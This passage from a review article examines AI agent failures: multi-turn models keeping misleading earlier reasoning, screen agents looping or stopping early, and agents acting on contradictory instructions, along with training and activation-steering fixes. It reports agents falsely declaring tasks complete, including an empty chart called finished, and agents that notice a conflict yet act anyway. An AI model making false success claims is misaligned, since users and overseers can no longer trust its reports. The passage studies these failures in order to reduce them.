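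The researchers collected wrong final answers to problems that the same model usually solved when given all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of these errors to the model's earlier responses. It also rated the last two responses about as similar to each other when the final answer was wrong as when it was right, so the models seemed to keep good and bad reasoning alike. Both results depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and an earlier response can lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model doesn't copy it.

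Their remedy uses reinforcement learning on conversations where the model does worse than it would with a single complete prompt. The reward for a final response m is

reward = correctness + α × [Πₜ π₀(mₜ | full problem, m₁ … mₜ₋₁)]^(1/length).

The second term uses the original model as its own expert. It is the typical probability that the model would give to each token mₜ if it had the complete problem without the misleading conversation history.

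Reinforcement learning with the second term raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on math problems given in pieces from 63.8% to 85.7%. Reinforcement learning without that term reached 80.3%, and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers reached 74.0%. When the user corrected earlier mistakes, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 82.2% with the term, slightly below the 83.6% without it. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from practice with correctness rewards. Chen and colleagues found that, after training, responses still resembled the previous ones when those had been useful, but resembled them less when they had been misleading.

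None of these models was inactive. They kept answering, but their answers didn't take proper account of the new information.

### Loops and early stops on a screen

Agents that operate phones and computers from screenshots provide more direct evidence about stopping. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, describes two errors. In premature completion, the agent prepares the right result but declares success before the last step, such as saving a file or sending a message. In a repetitive action loop, it repeats the same action or short sequence of actions without making progress.

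The team reviewed every failed run by an earlier model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on two tests with real phones. Misreading the screen was the most common main fault, at 24.7% of failures. Loops were the main fault in 14.3%, and early stops were part of a leftover category that made up 7.7%. The team attributes the loops to training in simulators, where actions nearly always work, so the model gets little practice at recovering when a real app doesn't respond.

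A single early stop ends the run, so it can cause failure without a loop. If an agent has a 1% chance of wrongly declaring success at each step, it has a 63% chance of stopping too soon on a task that needs 100 steps. Label imbalance doesn't easily explain these errors either. Successful demonstrations normally contain many actions and a single stop, so an agent that copies them accurately should rarely stop.

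Misleading information can also make an agent stop early. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues gave a web-research agent 128 hard questions, running each twice. When they periodically cleared its history, the agent answered before the step limit in 29.3% of runs, and 56.0% of those answers were correct. When they replaced the history with a summary, it answered early in 63.7% of runs, but only 37.4% of those answers were correct. The summaries often presented guesses as facts. The agent's overall score was still slightly higher with summaries, at 27.7% compared with 25.0%, so answering early wasn't always a bad choice.

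### Practice with rare actions

Alibaba's team trained its own agent on situations where common errors begin, rewarding it for choosing the right action and penalizing it for repeating earlier ones. The success rate rose from 72.9% to 82.4% on a test set built around loops, and from 81.0% to 86.2% on one built around premature completion.

The team also rebalanced the data, raising the share of rare actions, such as asking the user a question or pressing and holding an icon, from 19.9% to about 40%. The average reward for rare actions rose from 71.5% to 77.9%, but the reward for frequent actions such as clicking also rose, from 88.3% to 92.3%, so the gap shrank by only 2.4 points. Because the team combined rebalancing with reinforcement learning, the results don't show how much the rebalancing contributed.

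Higher rewards for single actions may not lead to more finished tasks. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *GUI-Libra* that step-by-step accuracy on recordings is a poor predictor of screen agents' success. One reason is that several actions may be right at a given step, while the recording contains only one.

In a later stage of training, Alibaba's agent practiced whole tasks and earned a reward only if a program confirmed the result. After this training, it checked its work more often, and the share of its success claims that were false fell by 11.2%. In one case, the earlier version produced an empty chart and declared the task complete. The new version reopened the file, found the problem and fixed it.

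Rewards for speed could undo some of this. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, point out that a general penalty for long runs may favor a short failure over a success. They compared successful runs only with each other, favoring the shorter ones, and treated failed runs separately. On tasks that every compared method completed, this cut the average run from 9.1 steps to 8.2. The overall success rate rose from 47.3% to 50.0%.

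### Agents that act when they should stop

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested the opposite error, where an agent acts when it should stop. They altered ordinary instructions so that an agent could not sensibly follow them. For example, they asked it to save a file with the delete button, or to click a red button when every button was blue. The correct response was to stop and report the conflict.

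On average, ten models chose the right action for over 70% of the ordinary instructions but under 10% of the conflicting ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on instructions that contradicted themselves, at 31.5%, but scored only 11.5% when the instruction conflicted with the screen. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway. The robot policies that moved when given an empty instruction had a similar fault.

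Telling the models to check for conflicts helped some of them a lot. GPT-5 went from 4.4% to 50.6% on self-contradictory instructions, with no loss on ordinary ones. UI-Venus-1.5, a model specialized for screens, went only from 0.9% to 2.2%.

The researchers then changed the internal activations of five open models by adding a direction that favors stopping, but only when a model's state resembled those recorded for conflicting instructions. Together with the prompt, this raised success on conflicting instructions from 6.9% to 58.6% and lowered it on ordinary ones from 75.8% to 73.2%. When they added the direction on every input, one model's success on ordinary instructions fell from 76.8% to 29.2%, the same trade-off as with the weights at the red light.

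Most of these tests covered a single step. In a small test of longer tasks, where the conflict appeared only after several steps, one model stopped correctly in 2% of cases without help and in 36% with both measures.

### Which of the four conditions apply?

The four conditions for an inaction attractor can also describe a loop if "inaction" is replaced by "the repeated action".

| Condition | Repeating an action | Stopping early |
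|---|---|---|
| It dominates the training labels | Not documented | Unlikely, since a demonstration normally has one stop |
| The agent's input shows that it did this before | Documented | No, because the first stop ends the run |
| Doing it recreates the input | Partly documented | No, because there is no further input |
| The cue for doing something else is weak or rare | Documented in some cases | Plausible, since unsaved work can look finished |

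When a click has no effect, the screen stays the same, but the agent's history gains another example of clicking. In that respect the agent may be worse off than the stopped car, whose speed reading stays at zero however long it waits. The agent may also be treating its own actions as evidence of what a competent expert would do, which Ortega and colleagues described as self-delusion.

If clearing the history breaks a loop, the loop depended on something in that history, because the model's weights haven't changed. If the agent repeats the same action on the same screen with an empty history, the cause is more likely to be its training or the screen. Alibaba's report doesn't include this test, so the loops it describes could have either cause.

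The closest case to a collapse into inaction comes from Wan and colleagues' household environment. After an unexpected result, an agent apparently decided that its task was impossible and wrote "exit". The run didn't end, and the agent kept writing "exit" until its history was next cleared. This is a single case, but the agent was doing nothing useful, and every step added another "exit" to the history it could read.
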